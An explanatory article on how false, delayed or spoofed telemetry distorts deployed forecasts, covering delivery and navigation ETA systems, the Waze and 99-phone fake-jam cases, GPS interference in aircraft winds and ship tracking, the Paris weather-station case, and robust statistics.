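# How false or delayed telemetry changes the forecasts of deployed prediction models

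## How does a forecast in daily use depend on telemetry?

Telemetry is the stream of readings that devices send automatically and continuously, such as the position of a phone, the speed of a bus, the temperature at a weather station, the value on an electricity meter, or the moment when a restaurant accepts an order. Each reading is a record with a value, a source and a time. Many everyday forecasts come from models that take telemetry as input. Navigation apps forecast travel times this way, grid operators forecast electricity demand, weather services forecast rain, and delivery platforms forecast when a meal will arrive. Each model is a mathematical function whose parameters engineers have fitted to past readings. It turns the latest readings into an estimate for the next minutes, hours or days.

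A deployed model gets its information about the road or the grid only from its readings. If some of them are false, late or missing, the forecast can be wrong even when the software works as designed. Sometimes the cause is deliberate, as in spoofing, where someone makes a false reading look like a genuine one from a real source. Often it is an accident, such as a broken sensor or a lost connection. Both kinds of error reach the model by the same path, and they often look alike in the data.

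Delivery times make a convenient main case, because several of the companies that forecast them have described their systems in print.

### A courier service as an example

A courier service that delivers restaurant meals in one city might run two forecasts. One is the delivery time that a customer sees at checkout. The couriers' phones send their positions every few seconds. For each segment, or short stretch of road, a server averages the crossing times of all phones that passed in the last five minutes. This average is a feature, a number computed from readings and given to the model. The model adds up the segment times along the route, then adds an allowance for cooking and handover. Five phones may cross a main-street segment in five minutes at noon, but only one or none may cross a side-street segment in the same amount of time at night.

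The other forecast is the number of orders on the coming day. Its inputs are past order counts, mainly from the day before and the same weekday a week earlier. When a model's inputs are past values of the quantity it forecasts, statisticians call them lag features. The manager uses the forecast to decide how many couriers to schedule. Every Sunday night the service retrains both models on its last 60 days of data.

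Real platforms also use forecasts like the order forecast. *Spatio-Temporal Demand Prediction for Food Delivery Using Attention-Driven Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists courier staffing, shift scheduling and repositioning idle couriers among the uses of demand forecasts on food-delivery platforms. In an older engineering post, Uber describes forecasts of where, when and how many ride requests will come in, and notes that holidays such as New Year's Eve are hard to forecast because there is little past data for them.

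### From the phone to the forecast

Suppose a courier's phone crosses a road segment at 18:02. The phone works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network with a time and an identifier. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) is the newest full account of what happens next at a large platform. It describes Uber's system DeepETT (Deep Estimated Travel Time). Uber receives a position from each trip about every four seconds, or tens of billions of updates a day. Software then matches the positions to a map of around 100 million road segments and calculates a traversal time for each crossing of a segment. A matching error can turn a true position into a false traversal time, for instance when the software places a phone on the motorway instead of the service road beside it.

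Uber aggregates individual traversal times before passing them to DeepETT. It does so over the segment itself, neighbouring roads and wider regions, for the last hour, the past days and weeks, and a long-term baseline. The model can rely mostly on recent crossings of the segment when the road is busy, and can shift weight to the neighbourhood or the region when there is little traffic. Each traversal time therefore enters several features, and its influence on each depends on how many other phones contributed.

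*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a related design, used some years earlier, that predicts the estimated time of arrival (ETA) from live and historical speeds. The live data cover 17 windows of two minutes each. The historical data are averages over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week. The paper also tests two simple baselines, one using only live speeds and the other only historical speeds. In New York, for trips starting at once on a stretch of about 20 road segments, the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 42.3 seconds with live speeds and 48.0 seconds with historical speeds. For trips an hour ahead, the errors were 69.6 and 51.8 seconds. The full model had lower errors than both baselines, at 36.8 seconds for immediate trips and 46.6 seconds for trips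 an hour ahead. These tests used ordinary data, but they suggest that a false live reading should do most harm to forecasts for the next few minutes, and that corrupted history should matter more for later ones.

Every five minutes, DeepETT forecasts the mean traversal time of each segment for up to three hours ahead. A routing engine uses these values to find the fastest route and adds them up along that route to get a first arrival estimate, which another model then refines. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes Uber's earlier version of this second model, a neural network that adds a learned correction to the routing engine's estimate. Its inputs include the time, the origin and destination, the type of trip, and again the live and historical speeds. In that design, a wrong speed could thus affect the arrival estimate twice, through the sum over the route and through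 the correction.

In forecasts of meal delivery times, order events and couriers' statuses are telemetry just as positions are, and errors in them can also change the forecast. *Precision in Motion* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides a delivery at the American platform DoorDash into the assignment of a courier, the trip to the restaurant, the pickup and the trip to the customer. Its model uses the order volume of the past 30 minutes, counted in five-minute steps, because orders queue up when couriers are scarce and the delay accumulates. Keeta, the overseas delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, has to give its estimate before it has assigned a courier or a route. *UME* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Keeta's model uses the number of idle couriers and the recent order assignments in the area, together with long-run averages such as a restaurant's usual preparation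 time.

### What the forecast sets in motion

Hu and colleagues explain that Uber uses arrival estimates to help set fares, calculate pickup times and match drivers with riders. Freight companies use arrival estimates to plan their loading docks. Routing engines also use travel-time forecasts for road segments to choose routes. Cirit and colleagues compare two trips in São Paulo that set off in the same direction at 8:10 a.m., one using the old traffic forecasts and the other using DeepETT. The routing engine chose different routes, and the arrival estimate was off by 1.2 minutes with the old forecasts and two seconds with DeepETT. Because forecasts affect routes, a wrong forecast can also change later telemetry. If the model forecasts congestion on a clear road, the routing engine sends fewer drivers along it, so fewer phones send data that could correct the forecast.

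Companies also store the readings for training. Uber saves DeepETT's live features and retrains the model weekly. Keeta retrains every three days on the latest 60 days of data. The Google Maps design uses actual traversal times as labels, the correct answers that the model is trained to predict. An older DoorDash post describes a single feature store that supplies both training and live predictions. This helps because a model works best on inputs prepared in the same way as its training data, but one wrong value in the store can affect both training and live predictions.

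After each weekly retraining, DeepETT's forecasts drifted too high or too low over the following days, by amounts that varied with the city and the time of day. Small errors per segment added up to much larger ones per trip. Uber's engineers fixed the drift by continuously comparing recent forecasts with the latest observed traversal times and correcting the forecasts to match. In principle, false traversal times could now also shift forecasts without any retraining, though Cirit and colleagues report no such case.

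### Where readings go wrong

The table marks the weak points along this path.

| Stage | Deliberate falsification | Delay or loss | Accidental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | False position or status; Sybil identities (many fake devices run by one party) | Empty battery, closed app | Poor satellite reception, faulty sensor, wrong clock |
| Transmission | Altered or repeated records | Network gap, then a backlog | Duplicate or incomplete records |
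| Aggregation | Tampering by someone with access | Readings that miss their time window | Wrong road, wrong unit |
| Forecast | Unauthorised override | Old forecast still on display | Mistaken manual adjustment |
| Storage | Altered records or labels | Labels that miss the retraining | Faulty period kept as normal data |

Some delays do no harm. Google Maps serves its forecasts from a lookup table that it refreshes at intervals, and Derrow-Pinion and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy when the interval grew from 15 seconds to two minutes. Delays cause problems when a forecast uses a stale reading, one that newer information should have replaced. This is more likely when several feeds update at different intervals, and Wani warns in *Ten quick tips for improving estimated time of arrival predictions* (2025) that such mismatches carry errors through to the ETA.

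The last steps before a forecast reaches the customer can fail even when every sensor works. Wei, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Part 4*, give an example from DoorDash. During storms and large events, staff could add minutes to an area's delivery estimates by uploading a spreadsheet. The system barely checked these files, so wrong or outdated values got in easily. The tool also kept no history, so engineers had to search several databases to find out who had changed what. DoorDash has since moved the adjustments to a console that can check value limits and expiry times and that records every change.

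The published designs offer some protection against extreme values. DoorDash's model sorts numerical inputs such as travel duration into buckets, which cap extreme values, but one part of the model also receives the original numbers, so the protection is only partial. Hu and colleagues removed trips of more than two hours from their data. Both they and the Google Maps team trained with a version of the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which keeps a few extreme labels from dominating the fit. Engineers chose these measures for data that is noisy but not falsified. The measures protect much less against plausible artifacts, which are features of the data that do not reflect the world but have values within the range and pattern of ordinary data. An example is a false crossing time of 90 seconds on a street that usually takes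 60.

### Evasion, poisoning and false data injection

Security researchers classify deliberate falsification by when it takes effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that its present output is wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training data so that later outputs are wrong. At the courier service, falsifying crossing times at 18:00 to spoil the delivery estimates at 18:05 is evasion. Falsifying crossing times in the 60-day training set, so that the model learns to treat a street as slow on Fridays, is poisoning.

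The taxonomy has two limits when applied to forecasts. It leaves out flaws that arise without an attacker, such as a frozen sensor. Its account of evasion also deals mostly with classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the model misclassifies an image of a stop sign. A forecast is a number that can be wrong by any amount, so whether adding three minutes to an estimate counts as a successful attack depends on how the estimate is used.

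Outside the taxonomy, people often call both kinds of attack "data poisoning". *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) uses the term for work by Alfeld and colleagues on autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values. In that work, the adversary alters the initial values that go into the forecast, which is evasion under NIST's definition if the model is already trained. Guidance for practitioners can also mix the two. *AI Data Security* (2025), a sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, covers data for both training and operation, and ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* describes one of the sheet's three risk areas as maliciously modified, or "poisoned", data.

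Power engineers use a different term, false data injection, for inserting false measurements into a monitoring or forecasting system. The term applies whether the harm comes at once or after retraining. Transport researchers have borrowed it and now use it alongside "data poisoning". For example, *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (2024) cites a study of false data injection on transport networks.

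A single false reading can corrupt both a model's inputs and its training data. Say a courier service records 400 orders on a Tuesday when there were really 300. The wrong count is an input to Wednesday's forecast and, a week later, to the next Tuesday's. From Sunday night it is also a label in the training data, so the model learns from it as if it were correct. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in factories and power plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal running because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

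### What defines a threat

A claim that someone could "fool the forecast" needs to specify what the attacker can change, because controlling one phone, a thousand Sybil identities or the feature store gives very different powers. The NIST taxonomy separates control of training data from control of live inputs, and also distinguishes attackers by whether they can choose the labels. Many poisoning studies assume that they cannot, for example because an outside party assigns the labels. Travel-time models have less of this protection, since the traversal time a phone produces today may be a label next week.

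What an attacker can do also depends on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its training data. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as a very strong assumption that is useful mainly for testing the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs, perhaps by sending queries. Anyone who opens a delivery service's app and looks at the estimates has this much access. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's architecture but not its parameters.

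An attacker may want a particular wrong forecast, such as ten extra minutes on every delivery from one restaurant, or may want to make estimates so erratic that customers and dispatchers stop using them. NIST classes the first as a violation of integrity and the second as a violation of availability. The attacker's aim affects the chance of discovery. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in its standard accuracy figures, whereas they call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. At the courier service, a ten-minute error at one restaurant would barely change the city-wide average error.

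How far an experiment applies to a real service also depends on these answers. A study in which the attacker knows the model and can alter every input may show that a weakness exists, but it gives little idea of what a person with one phone and the public app could do.

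## Has false telemetry changed real services and forecasts?

False telemetry has changed real services and forecasts, at least for short periods. Researchers and an artist have made navigation apps show traffic jams on clear roads, and interference with satellite navigation has put false positions into shipping systems and wrong wind data into weather systems. There is much less evidence about how wrong the resulting forecasts were. In most of the known cases, the visible damage was a false map, a false count or a lost bet, and nobody published a comparison with the forecast that accurate data would have produced.

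### Traffic jams on clear roads

The most complete record comes from an experiment on Waze, a navigation app that had more than 50 million users at the time. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) ran many copies of the app on their own computers and gave each copy an invented position, creating fake drivers known as Sybil identities. They ran the experiment on the roads of their campus, the Technion in Haifa, to keep the effect on real users small.

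Before the attack, Waze recommended a 1.5-kilometre route with a forecast time of three minutes. Then 15 fake drivers made that route appear jammed. The map showed traffic moving at 8 km/h, and Waze recommended a 1.6-kilometre route that would take four minutes. If Waze was choosing the fastest route, its forecast for the old one must have risen above four minutes, although nothing had changed on the road. A driver who followed the advice would have lost about a minute.

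Ben Sinai and colleagues needed several attempts to succeed. Fake drivers who stood still had no effect, perhaps because Waze classified them as users who had opened the app but not yet set off. Fake slow drivers had no effect at first either. Traffic on the campus is always slow, and the team concluded that Waze compared current speeds with past speeds on the same road. They therefore had to falsify the road's recent history as well as its current traffic. Nothing indicates that Waze retrained a model on the false speeds, so the attack was evasion rather than poisoning, although it first corrupted the baseline that Waze used for comparison.

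The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the fake drivers had stopped, while Waze worked from stale readings. The team also filed false obstacle reports by hand, which appeared on nearby users' maps but did not affect routing. Automatic position data therefore affected the forecast more than these manual reports did.

All of this happened on quiet roads in 2014. The team chose the campus partly because many real Waze users drove there, but the share of genuine phones on the jammed road is unknown, as is the number of fake drivers a busy motorway would have required.

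Six years later the artist Simon Weckert got a similar result from Google Maps with real phones. *Google Maps Hacks* (2020) describes how a handcart carrying 99 second-hand smartphones turned a green street red on the map. The phones reported their true positions and speeds, but Google Maps wrongly treated 99 slow phones as a street full of slow cars.

Two of the first press reports, 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* and Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), pointed out that Weckert had not explained his method and could have staged the video. But a senior engineer at Google Maps wrote on Twitter that he believed the hack was possible, and Google did not dispute it. In its statement, Google welcomed "creative uses of Google Maps" and joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries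 but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". It also said that its traffic data come from a variety of sources and refresh continuously. After speaking to a Google spokesperson, 9to5Google added that Google normally treats a large number of devices running Maps in one place as proof of a jam. Google more or less confirmed the mechanism, but its statement gave no figures from its own records of the event.

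Weckert later told a German newspaper that the trick worked only if every phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The cart had to keep moving, and often had to go up and down the same street before Maps showed a jam. When a real car with Maps running drove past, Maps showed normal traffic again.

That last detail implies that Google must have used some rule other than averaging the speeds of all phones on the street. With 99 phones at 4 km/h and one car at 40 km/h, the average is 4.4 km/h, which still looks like a jam. Perhaps the software took a single fast crossing as evidence that the road was open. Under that kind of rule, a false jam would be hard to sustain on any street with real traffic.

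No one knows how many drivers took another route because of the cart. Weckert says the work caused rerouting, but Android Police (2020) noted that he avoided rush hour and mostly kept to smaller streets, so he probably affected only a handful of people. The Technion team had recorded arrival estimates before and after, but no one did so for the cart. A street's colour shows current traffic, but forecasts for a trip an hour later can rely heavily on historical speeds, so those estimates may have changed much less.

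Weckert had the idea after watching Google Maps react to crowds at demonstrations in Berlin and Hong Kong. If he was right, people on foot had already produced the same artifact by accident.

### Ride-hailing and delivery

Services that match drivers with customers also use reported positions to count the idle cars or couriers in an area, so a driver who reports a false position changes that count. Similarly, an order that nobody means to accept changes the apparent demand. Keeta's and DoorDash's delivery forecasts use counts of this sort, so either falsehood could in principle lengthen or shorten the estimates given to uninvolved customers.

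Outside interference can falsify the positions of every driver in a region at once, through no fault of the drivers or the delivery service. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that Israel used GPS spoofing extensively in 2024 to defend itself against missiles, which severely disrupted services from dating apps to deliveries. The article mentions this only in passing and gives no figures for late deliveries or wrong estimates.

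### Winds from aircraft

Weather forecasts depend on satellite navigation too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It produces the analysis by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short earlier forecast. These observations include winds calculated from Mode-S messages, which aircraft send to air traffic control. The wind is the difference between an aircraft's motion over the ground and its motion through the air. Motion over the ground normally comes from satellite navigation, so GPS interference can make the calculated wind wrong even when the aircraft's other instruments work.

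In May 2025 the centre began using such winds from much of the world in its daily forecasts. ECMWF attributed gaps in that month's coverage of parts of eastern Europe and the Middle East to GPS interference, and also acknowledged "occasional bad data that was not detected". The gaps are the milder problem because the analysis can still use other observations and the earlier forecast, whereas bad wind data that passes the checks can pull the analysis away from the actual weather.

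*Assimilation of Global Mode-S winds*, an April 2025 conference poster by Ingleby of ECMWF, maps the typical difference from October 2024 to January 2025 between observed winds and those in a short earlier forecast. The differences are large at some points in eastern Europe. Ingleby attributes these bad values to GPS jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellite signals instead of imitating them.

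The published figures cannot show whether interference made any forecast worse, because they measure the effect of the whole data set. In the trials, the number of aircraft winds that the centre used each day rose from 691,000 to 1,695,000. Its 12-hour forecasts of tropical winds were up to about 8% closer to independent aircraft measurements. Over Europe the effect was roughly neutral, since the comparison forecasts already used European Mode-S winds. Even with the interference, the new data clearly did more good than harm, but those averages could hide a local error downwind of a jammed area.

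The centre has better evidence of damage from an earlier episode, in which the readings were genuine. It started using European Mode-S winds in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many of the aircraft that normally supply wind data. By the summer of 2022, air traffic had recovered and central Europe was producing a huge number of reports. Ingleby explains in *Two assimilation/observation problems found via diagnostic maps* that the observations were of good quality but made the forecasts worse because they were locally too dense for the system. The density made the equations behind the analysis ill-conditioned, or hard for a computer to solve accurately. Reports from neighbouring points also tend to share errors, so a hundred of them can carry much less information than a hundred independent reports.

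ECMWF stopped using the aircraft data in November 2022 and resumed a year later with a stricter limit on how many reports it used. It divides the air into boxes and uses one aircraft report from each. In the 2025 version, a box covers 30 minutes and is 44 kilometres wide at low levels and 95 kilometres wide near cruising height. After the change, ECMWF used about 1.25% of the European Mode-S reports, compared with about 5% in 2020.

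Unusually large differences between the winds and the analysis revealed the 2022 problem, much as large differences from the short forecast revealed the areas with jamming. Such a difference, called a residual, is not enough on its own to determine whether the reading is false or the system is handling a true reading badly.

The same poster describes an accidental fault that closely resembles spoofing. In late 2023, some Boeing 787s flying between China and Australia reported the wrong sign of latitude whenever they were south of the equator, so a wind measured at 10 degrees south was reported at 10 degrees north. ECMWF's checks kept the worst of these values out of the analysis, but others got in, and staff noticed the problem only when they looked at a map of the tropical west Pacific. They alerted the Chinese weather service through the World Meteorological Organization, and the faulty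 reports disappeared from the international feed. Ingleby does not estimate how the misplaced winds affected the forecasts.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

A weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris became the subject of a criminal investigation in spring 2026. Its automatic instruments, run by Météo-France, the French weather service, recorded temperature jumps of about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then climbed from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity reading dropped abruptly.

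Humidity would be expected to drop if the air at the station had really warmed, so the station's own readings were consistent. But no other station in the area recorded the jump, according to an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

Polymarket, a website for bets on real-world events, used the readings to settle wagers on the day's highest temperature in Paris. One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. According to Bubblemaps, the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual wager. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than double that month's usual volume for Paris temperature bets.

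The jumps and the payouts are established, but tampering is only a strong suspicion. Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, also reported this. In a statement to DL News, the agency cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and its analysis of the data. The method, if there was tampering, is unknown. People in online forums proposed a hair dryer or a lighter, but Euronews (2026) described the hair-dryer story as unverified.

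Polymarket stopped using the Charles de Gaulle readings on 19 April and now settles its Paris bets on a station at Le Bourget airport. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July the French gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), wrote in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the sensors "may have been hacked", but it named no suspect. It had just ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promotes illegal gambling, and it mentioned the weather bets as an example of wagers that appeared to be rigged. In August Polymarket announced that it was challenging the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

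The jumps changed the recorded high for the day, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the temperature, but none of these accounts reports that the jumps changed a weather forecast. A trader could therefore lose a bet despite forecasting the real temperature correctly, or win one with a bad forecast. Engineers who scored or retrained a forecasting model on the station's uncorrected record would likewise be treating the false reading as the correct answer.

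Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, was among those who reported the anomaly to Météo-France. He warned that pilots and controllers rely on the same station for takeoffs and landings, and that an error there can be dangerous. The accounts of the two evenings mention no flight that got into difficulty.

### Ships in the wrong place

The largest measured body of false telemetry comes from shipping. Passenger ships and all vessels above 300 gross tons must carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course. The position comes from the ship's GPS receiver. If a counterfeit signal overpowers the real satellite signals, the receiver calculates a false position and the transmitter broadcasts it. Users of AIS data include companies that track cargoes and energy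 analysts who follow the world's oil shipments.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, interference disrupted the navigation of thousands of vessels in the Persian Gulf. On screen, supertankers appeared to circle over dry land and cargo ships appeared to cross airports. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" Iran was behind the spoofing.

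On 10 March, ships off the coast of the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026). MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking service, compared the tracks with the ships' reported headings and with other movements at the same time, and concluded that the voyages were not real. A maritime security centre had counted more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in the region over the previous 24 hours.

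A false position that shows a ship heading for a strait that 130 to 150 vessels cross on an average day is harder to rule out than one that puts a ship on a runway. The analytics firm Kpler told its customers that it was filtering out false crossings of the strait and incorrect port calls. Without this filtering, each false crossing could count as a cargo leaving the Gulf, and a forecast of oil arrivals in Asia or Europe might include that cargo.

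No published figure shows how far any such forecast moved, and the change would be hard to work out afterwards. Fighting had nearly stopped commercial traffic through the strait, and many ships were at anchor or waiting in port, so forecasts of arrival times would have failed that week even with perfect position data.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, places the Hormuz episode in a longer record. It examined the AIS broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The researchers' software predicted each ship's next position from its previous motion. It flagged any report that put the ship more than 5 kilometres from the predicted point, implied a speed above 60 knots, or placed the ship on land. An episode counted only if at least 70% of the reports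 in half an hour were flagged. The software then searched for places where many unrelated ships had such episodes at the same time, because a broken transmitter affects only one ship.

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, fewer than 1% of the total. The episodes clustered in 31 zones, and half lasted 40 minutes or less. There are independent reports of spoofing in 13 of the zones. In another nine, the ships' tracks have patterns so regular that Raymaker and colleagues also regard them as strong evidence of spoofing. The evidence for the remaining nine is suggestive.

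Some zones lasted or returned. The software found one in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war. In January 2025 it also found false tracks in the Red Sea at the same latitude, to five decimal places, as the one along which the container ship *MSC Antonia* appeared to sail before it ran aground that May. False positions that recur in one place can end up in a model's historical averages.

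The number of affected ships depends heavily on the definition. In the Gulf of Mexico, where one burst of jumps occurred on 31 December, the monthly peak was 13 ships under the strict rule and 1,196 if every implausible report counted. The strict rule also misses small displacements, short episodes and attacks on single ships, so Raymaker and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. To check for false alarms, they ran the software on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reports of spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1% of the ships in the median port.

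AIS data cannot reveal the transmitter, because it contains the position that a receiver calculated and nothing about the signal it received. *SeaSpoofFinder*, a public tool that maps suspicious jumps in the same kind of data, also has this limit, so *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) calls these jumps potential spoofing events, some of which may have other causes.

Some ships falsify their own broadcasts. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that were probably doing so, again depending on the threshold. One was the tanker *Hyperion*, which appeared inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route looked normal. People in the port could see where the tanker was, but a false track deceives distant observers such as regulators and commodity trackers, who have only the telemetry. Falsifying its track is safer for a ship than switching off its transmitter,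 which would attract the attention of insurers and ports.

The study measured positions and did not test any forecast. A rough calculation suggests that the effect on forecasts would vary widely. At 15 knots a ship covers 5 kilometres in about 11 minutes, so a position error of that size would hardly change the arrival forecast for a two-week voyage, but a false port call could make the same forecast wrong by days.

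### Why measured forecast errors are rare

Measuring the harm requires knowing what the forecast would have been with accurate readings. The Technion team could see this because it controlled the false input and checked the route before and after. ECMWF can run a second forecast without some observations, and it tested the new aircraft winds in much this way. However, the published results compare forecasts with and without the whole data set and do not isolate the effect of winds corrupted by interference. Researchers have also attacked weather models in the laboratory, where they can choose the false input and rerun the model as often as they like.

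Outsiders have no such comparison for a commercial service, because the company holds the readings, the forecasts and the record of what happened, and has little reason to publish an embarrassing error. The lack of published errors is therefore weak evidence that the errors were small. It is equally weak evidence for larger claims about false telemetry, such as Android Authority's concern that a fake jam might send ambulances on longer routes. Waze is the only live service described here with published forecasts from both before and after the falsification, and they differed by one minute on a campus road.

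## How does one false reading become a wrong forecast?

Software calculates a forecast from readings, so an error in one reading can be traced through the calculation. The forecast's sensitivity to a reading is the change in the forecast per unit change in that reading. If a delivery estimate rises by six seconds when one phone's crossing time rises by a minute, its sensitivity to that reading is 0.1. Sensitivity depends on how many readings there are, how the software combines them, and how the model uses the combined value.

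### Averaging the phones on one road

The effect of false readings on a travel-time estimate depends on how the server combines the readings. Suppose 20 couriers' phones cross a one-kilometre segment at 30 km/h, taking two minutes each, and two more phones falsely report 3 km/h, or 20 minutes each. If the server averages the 22 speeds, it gets 27.5 km/h, or 2.18 minutes, which is 9% too long. If it averages the travel times, it gets 3.64 minutes, which is 82% too long. If it uses the median, the middle value of the sorted readings, the estimate stays at two minutes.

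The averages differ because a slow crossing adds little to an average of speeds but a lot to an average of times. Speeds cannot fall below zero, so even two stationary phones could not push the speed-based estimate above 2.2 minutes, whereas a crossing time has no upper limit. Falsely fast phones distort the speed-based estimate more than the time-based one. The table shows both cases and how many falsely slow phones would add at least a minute to the estimate.

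| Server's method | Two false phones at 3 km/h | Two false phones at 120 km/h | False phones at 3 km/h needed to add a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the speeds, then convert to a time | 2.18 min | 1.57 min | 12 |
| Average the travel times | 3.64 min | 1.86 min | 2 |
| Take the median travel time | 2.00 min | 2.00 min | 20 |

The median matches the true crossing time here only because all the genuine phones took the same two minutes. In real traffic their times would vary, and two false slow phones would shift the median to a slightly slower genuine crossing. The median also leaves some information unused when every reading is true.

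### Influence function and breakdown point

The two averages in the example are equally sensitive to very small errors. If one of 22 phones reports a crossing time a few seconds too long, either estimate rises by about 1/22 of the error. The averages differ only when the error is large, so their sensitivity to small errors is a poor guide to how far a wildly false reading will shift the estimate.

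The influence function covers errors of any size, as long as few readings are false. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of a statistic. Take a statistic T, let a small share ε of the readings have the value x, and divide the resulting change in T by that share:

IF(x) = [T(with a share ε of readings at x) − T(genuine readings only)] / ε, as ε approaches zero.

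In the example, a crossing time of x minutes has an influence of x − 2 minutes on the average travel time. A 20-minute crossing has an influence of 18 minutes, and multiplying that by the false share of 2/22 gives the error of 1.64 minutes. For the speed-based estimate, the influence is 2 × (1 − 2/x) minutes, which stays below two minutes however slow the false phone is.

A statistic's breakdown point is the largest share of false readings it can tolerate before they can move its value without limit. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined the concept for sequences of estimators. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme reading can move it arbitrarily far, while the median's is just under one half, as Loh (2023) explains in *Robust statistics*.

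However, a customer cares about an error of ten minutes, not about whether the error could become infinite. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a measure of how many readings must change to move a statistic by a set amount, and a reverse measure of the largest shift that a given number of changed readings can cause. The last column of the table applies the first measure to the courier example, but it adds phones with crossing times fixed at 20 minutes, whereas the paper replaces existing readings with arbitrary values. On this measure, the speed-based average is much closer to the median than to the average of travel times, even though a plain mean of either speeds or times has a breakdown point of zero.

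### Errors in past values

An error in one day's order count affects later forecasts. Suppose the courier service forecasts each day's orders as 0.6 times the previous day's orders plus 0.4 times the orders on the same weekday a week earlier. If Tuesday's count is again 400 instead of the true 300, Wednesday's forecast is 0.6 × 100 = 60 orders too high.

On Tuesday evening the manager may also want a forecast for Thursday. Nobody yet knows Wednesday's orders, so the model uses its own forecast for Wednesday. *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020) describes the same procedure, in which each forecast builds on the one before. Thursday's error is 0.6 times Wednesday's error of 60, or 36 orders. The error shrinks to about five by Monday, then rises to about 43 the following Tuesday, when the false count enters the formula directly with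 a weight of 0.4. The false excess of 100 orders therefore adds about 186 orders to the manager's forecast for the next seven days.

The error is smaller if the manager forecasts only one day at a time and the later counts are true. Wednesday's forecast is still 60 too high, the forecasts for Thursday to Monday are unaffected, and the next Tuesday's forecast is 40 too high.

Forecasting models often give the latest readings the most weight. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes this about ARIMA models, a common family of linear models, and warns that outliers near the start of a forecast can severely affect it. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) tests the effect of a false reading by adding one new observation that is too large or too small by a chosen percentage.

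If demand follows the formula, a real surge of 100 orders on Tuesday brings 60 extra orders on Wednesday on average, and the large weights correctly raise the forecast. When the reading is false, the forecast goes wrong because the model gives it the same weight as a real one. Statisticians call a real shock of this kind an innovation outlier, and a false value in an otherwise true series an additive outlier. *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination* (2026) explains that an additive outlier changes the observed series at one point only, while an innovation outlier in an autoregressive series spreads through all later values. The record alone may not show which kind occurred, because several different processes can always produce the same contaminated series, as Agostinelli (2026) points out in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*.

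### Normalisation

Many neural forecasting models rescale their inputs so that a single model can serve both a quiet suburb and a busy centre. *NoRIN* (2026) describes one method, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), as nearly universal in modern forecasting models. RevIN subtracts the mean of a recent window from each reading and divides by the window's standard deviation, a measure of spread. After the model makes its forecast, the software multiplies it by the standard deviation and adds the mean back, as the formula in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) shows. A false reading can therefore affect the forecast both as an input and by changing the mean and standard deviation.

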